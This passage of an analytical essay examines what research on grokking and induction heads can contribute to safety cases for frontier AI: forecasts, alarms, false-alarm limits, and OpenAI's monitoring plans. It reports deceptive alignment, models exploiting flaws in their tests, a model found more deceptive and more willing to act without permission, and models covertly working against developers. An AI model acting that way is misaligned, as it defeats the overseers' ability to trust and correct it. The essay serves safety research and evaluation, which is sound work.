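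Researchers can test these accounts by ablation as soon as they have a trained network. Such tests have overturned some beliefs and confirmed others. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations are the main reason to doubt that induction heads are responsible for most few-shot learning in larger models. Their result was informative because the original hypothesis was specific enough to be wrong.

None of this justifies an account that fits only the runs it came from. Yongzhong Xu's curve for the lead time on SCAN fits closely, but it cannot forecast anything, identifies no removable part of the network, and gives later researchers nothing new to measure. Jeffares and van der Schaar's complaint applies fully to it. Excluded loss cannot forecast grokking either, but it comes from an account that identified which parts of the network to remove and predicted the effect of removing them.

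## What a safety argument can take from these accounts

An explanation's failure to predict anything matters more for some uses than for others. One demanding use is a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organised, evidence-based argument that a particular way of deploying a system is safe enough. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about applying them to frontier AI, the most capable models, as still young.

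Anthropic has published sketches of possible safety arguments. It considers a mathematical guarantee of safety probably infeasible, but thinks the argument should be clear and checkable and should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe. Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads partly because harmful abilities might also form abruptly. A safety case would have to turn that concern into specific claims about a specific model.

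### Four claims about a dangerous ability

Suppose developers worry that a model will abruptly learn during training to break into computer systems. Their safety case could rely on any of four claims, each of which needs different support from research on how abilities form.

| Claim | Is a post hoc account enough? | Does it need a forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| The ability will not appear in the next stretch of training | No | Yes |
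| The model does not have the ability now | Yes, if it covers every way of having the ability | No |
| Developers would notice the ability as it formed | Only in part, by showing what to measure | No, but the measurement has to work before training ends |
| Developers can prevent the ability from forming | Yes, if it identifies something the ability cannot form without | No |

### Preventing an ability, or showing that it is absent

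The strongest support for the claim about prevention comes from research on induction heads. Howe stopped induction heads from forming by removing repetition from the training text, and Şahin and colleagues greatly reduced copying by no longer rewarding it. Neither had to know when the heads would otherwise have formed. The grokking experiments are harder to interpret, because a transformer that did not grok within 30,000 steps at a fixed weight norm might have done so later. If the length of a training run is known, though, delaying grokking until after the run ends has the same effect as preventing it.

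The failed attempts matter just as much to a safety case. When Şahin and colleagues suppressed induction heads directly, their models developed other ways to copy, so an argument that relied on suppressing the known circuit would have been wrong. Removing the reward for copying worked much better, but it badly damaged the models' ability to pick answers out of the prompt. Trying to block hacking would probably damage ordinary programming ability in a similar way, since the two use many of the same skills.

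A claim that a model lacks an ability is about a model that already exists, so a post hoc account is a natural tool for assessing it. The usual alternative is to test the model on the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. Examining the model's internals might reveal an ability that it does not display.

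Grokking is a harmless example of an ability that behavioural tests can miss. Shortly before test accuracy jumped in Nanda and colleagues' main run, restricted loss had already begun to fall because part of the generalising circuit was in place. Test accuracy did not yet show that the network was learning to add unseen numbers, but anyone who already knew the key frequencies could have detected this from restricted loss.

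Showing that a network lacks a circuit is much harder than showing that it has one. A researcher who searches for a circuit and doesn't find it has ruled out only the form they searched for. For example, some networks add with the clock algorithm and others with the pizza algorithm, and one network that Şahin and colleagues trained copied well despite low prefix-matching scores.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers who disagree about the field's prospects, discusses how complete an explanation needs to be. One way to measure completeness is to replace part of a model with code that does only what the explanation describes. Replacing that part's output with its average lowers performance, and the measure is how much of this loss the code recovers. A sceptical participant guessed that code for strict induction would recover 10 to 20 per cent for an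 induction head. Adam Scherlis had preserved about 65 per cent with a similar idealisation in a very small model, so the figure probably depends heavily on the model.

Explaining even 90 per cent of a model's performance might be too little. On this measure, the smallest version of GPT-2 already achieves most of the performance of GPT-4, a far more capable model, so an explanation could recover nearly all of GPT-4's performance and still leave out everything that makes it more dangerous than GPT-2. The sceptic estimated that explaining less than about 98 per cent would be like falling back from GPT-4 to its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and suggested 99 per cent as a rough target.

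Another participant replied that models are probably a stack of simple rules interacting in messy ways, which would make 99 per cent unrealistic. The participant added that the differences that matter for safety may lie in a few crucial places, which an explanation could target. This answer is reasonable for an ability researchers already know about, but it helps much less with showing that a model contains no deceptive process. The same participant was pessimistic about showing that by listing all of a model's features.

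### Noticing an ability, or ruling it out in advance

Developers who want to notice an ability as it forms need to take frequent measurements during training. In the Pythia models that Howe examined, induction heads formed between consecutive snapshots, so anyone relying on those snapshots would have seen only that the ability was absent and then present.

A safety argument does not need a long lead time. Howe got only about 50 steps' notice of induction heads from the training loss. That is useless for planning but could be enough for software to pause the run automatically, as long as the ability does no harm in those first steps. Post hoc accounts help by showing what to measure. Nobody would have known to look for a few dominant frequencies before Nanda and colleagues studied the modular-addition circuit, but researchers can now look for them during a new run.

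Of the four claims, only the claim that an ability will not appear in the next stretch of training requires a forecast. Knowing how a finished circuit works is not enough to predict whether another will form in the next thousand steps. A flat test curve is no reassurance either, because grokking shows that test performance can stay flat for a long time and then improve.

A forecast used in a safety argument also must not predict a change later than it happens. With a batch size of 128 and a context of 1,024 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads will begin to form at 170 million tokens, but on average they began to form at 127 million, about a quarter earlier. A safety case that relied on none forming before 170 million would have failed, while an equal delay would have done no harm. Developers therefore need an estimate of the earliest plausible time, but a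 formula fitted to past runs gives a typical one.

### What 33 runs without a false alarm can support

Howe's alarm for induction heads is the best candidate for supporting such a claim, because it applies to individual runs and Howe tested it on runs in which induction could not form. The appropriate version of the rule gave no false alarms in 33 of these blocked runs. If the true false-alarm rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing none in 33 runs is (1 − p)³³. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, makes that probability equal to 0.05:

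(1 − p)³³ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/33) ≈ 0.087

Even if nearly 9 per cent of blocked runs set off the alarm, a researcher would see no alarms in 33 blocked runs about one time in twenty. The same calculation gives the number of runs without an alarm needed to support a stronger claim.

| Blocked runs, none with a false alarm | Highest false-alarm rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 33 | 8.7% |
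| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These limits hold only if the next run resembles the ones already counted. Howe's original rule also had no failures until it was applied to a second artificial language, and any limit calculated from the earlier runs would have been far too low.

False alarms are also less dangerous than missed events, since they waste time and money, while a missed event means the ability forms without warning. In Howe's three blind tests, 24 of 25 events fell inside the predicted window. With so few events, as many as about 18 per cent could fall outside it in the long run, and that figure combines two versions of the rule and several settings.

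Developers of a frontier model would start with none of these numbers. Most dangerous abilities have no known precursor. Even if someone found one, the developers would have no blocked runs at full scale on which to count false alarms, so they could not calculate a limit on their rate. They would also have only one run from which to estimate the time between the alarm and the ability forming, and in Howe's small networks that time changed with the training settings.

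They could calibrate the alarm on small models and argue that the results carry over, but the safety case would then also depend on that argument. The evidence for it is mixed. Previous-token heads formed before induction heads both in Howe's small networks and in public language models, which is encouraging. But the thresholds Howe fitted to grokking on arithmetic did not work on handwritten digits, even though both sets of networks were small.

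### Extrapolating a trend

A forecast does not have to come from a mechanism. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated a trend in how fast AI systems are improving at cyber tasks they carry out on their own. Newer models soon exceeded it, and the institute returned to the subject in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

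This kind of forecast has a large advantage over anything in the grokking literature because it concerns an ability that people fear and requires no knowledge of the circuits involved. The forecast was also specific enough to be proved wrong within months. An account of grokking that gives no date cannot be tested in that way, which is a weakness.

But the trend erred in the unsafe direction. Developers who had used it to argue that their next model would stay below some level of hacking skill could have been wrong, with no way of knowing beforehand. A fitted curve doesn't show what keeps progress at its current pace, so developers can't use it to tell which changes in training would speed progress up. They could add a safety margin, but they would have to guess its size. The trend also tracks progress from one model to the next, so it can't show when an ability will form within a training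 run.

An explanation could make a trend more useful by helping us tell when to stop trusting it. Howe found that the learning rate affects when induction heads form, so the constant in Aoyama and colleagues' formula may not hold if the learning rate changes. Nobody has comparable knowledge about when a trend in hacking would stop holding.

### Hopes for interpretability

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the modular-addition study, argued in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023) that people can reason about abilities that models do not yet have. One of his principles is that if an ability would lower the training loss, it will probably emerge eventually, even if there is little sign of it now. Induction heads fit this principle well. Copying lowers the loss on text that repeats itself, models reliably learn to do it, and they learn much less of it when training stops rewarding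 it. The principle doesn't predict when an ability will emerge, but it could help developers decide which precursors to look for beforehand.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic made a more direct proposal in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). Since a deceptive model might pass any test of its behaviour, he wanted developers to show that they understand what their model is doing and why. Understanding is difficult to measure, and he considered, as one option, asking developers to predict how the model would behave in new situations.

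Correct predictions would be a much better standard for a safety argument than a persuasive story about a circuit. But a correct prediction does not prove the explanation behind it, as the dispute over cosets showed.

Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and use induction heads as a case study in three chapters. They hope to use mechanistic interpretability alongside behavioural tests to evaluate, predict and control behaviour. But they say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk.

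### The sceptical case

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that the detailed approach can work. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far simpler model could probably do the same job. Shortening the explanation means dropping rare and awkward cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

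They also consider the field's record poor. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's activity into a small number of meaningful parts, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. DeepMind then gave this line of work lower priority.

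The modular-addition circuit partly supports the argument about length. Nanda and colleagues' formula is very short and accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the logits, and a single line of code could replace the network. No language model is likely to be that simple, but a safety case about one ability does not need to explain the whole model. Researchers have located induction heads in large models without explaining the rest. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because a model lacks an ability only if it lacks it in every case, including those that a short explanation leaves out.

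Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from higher-level patterns of activity, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of individual molecules. They favour representation engineering, which finds patterns spread over many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, for instance to make a model more honest. The method could well support claims about a model's current properties, or about preventing some behaviour. But it works on an existing model, so by itself it predicts the results of further training no better than circuit analysis does.

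Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that interpretability is a poor predictor of future systems, that detecting deception with it is out of reach, and that other measures against deception look more workable. His claim about prediction was largely right for the work available at the time. Howe's forecasts are a partial exception, but they came three years later and cover only one fairly simple ability.

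A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* had planned to write something similar to Segerie's post but dropped the idea after reading it. The participant still thought the post unfairly extended doubts about reverse engineering to less ambitious ways of using a model's internals, and that it undervalued putting some resources into speculative research whose benefits nobody can yet specify.

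### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

The participants in that dialogue agreed that mechanistic interpretability was not yet useful in practice. The sceptic wanted researchers to use it on real problems and compare its results with those of other methods. Part of the field has since moved in this direction. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out such a programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Barez and colleagues list pragmatic interpretability as one of six current approaches, alongside the ambitious goal of complete mechanistic understanding.

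The pragmatic approach is to choose a task that stands in for a safety problem and test whether a method does better on it than simpler methods. This is a good response to complaints about the field's record, because researchers can drop a method that loses to a baseline without arguing about whether it counts as understanding.

Howe's work on induction heads shows how the standard would apply to forecasts. Watching the training loss, the obvious easier method, gave far less warning than watching previous-token heads, so knowledge of the circuit helped. Golwala's warning signal for grokking still lacks such a comparison.

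Success on a substitute task may not carry over to the real problem. A method that reliably detects induction heads can detect a common ability with a known precursor, but a dangerous ability may be uncommon and have no known precursor.

### What OpenAI asks for

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says it wants to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

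According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include checking training data, penalising models that exploit flaws in their tests, and improving the isolated environments in which agents run. A live monitoring system would look for misaligned actions, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run. Zvi Mowshowitz's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* also includes approval by senior leaders, trying to anticipate how a run might go wrong, and the ability to return to an earlier version of the model.

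Neither summary includes forecasting a model's abilities from its internals. The closest item is the analysis of earlier runs. Most of the measures would help developers notice bad behaviour or limit the damage from it, and OpenAI can use them without knowing which circuits its models contain.

Monitoring has the same trade-off as an alarm for grokking. OpenAI wants the system to have high recall, meaning that it misses few misaligned actions, but high recall usually brings more false alarms. If each false alarm pauses an expensive run, the company will be under pressure to make the system less sensitive. Monitoring actions also cannot detect an ability that a model has gained but not yet used.

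The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express notes, and exclude deployment. Induction heads form much earlier, when a model is first learning from text, so the guidelines would not cover even a perfect forecast of their formation. Researchers would have to show separately that abilities acquired through reinforcement learning have precursors of the same kind.

Developers can do a lot without a forecast, as OpenAI showed at about the same time when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, citing press reports, writes that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without permission. These findings about an existing model were enough for the company to act on.

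By November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how well aligned a model is.

OpenAI has also engaged four outside organisations to make assessments that complement its safety cases, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about models covertly working against their developers: that training did not encourage this, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. None of these claims is about what the next stretch of training will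 produce. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Progress measures like those for grokking and induction heads could be useful for that work even if they gave very little warning.
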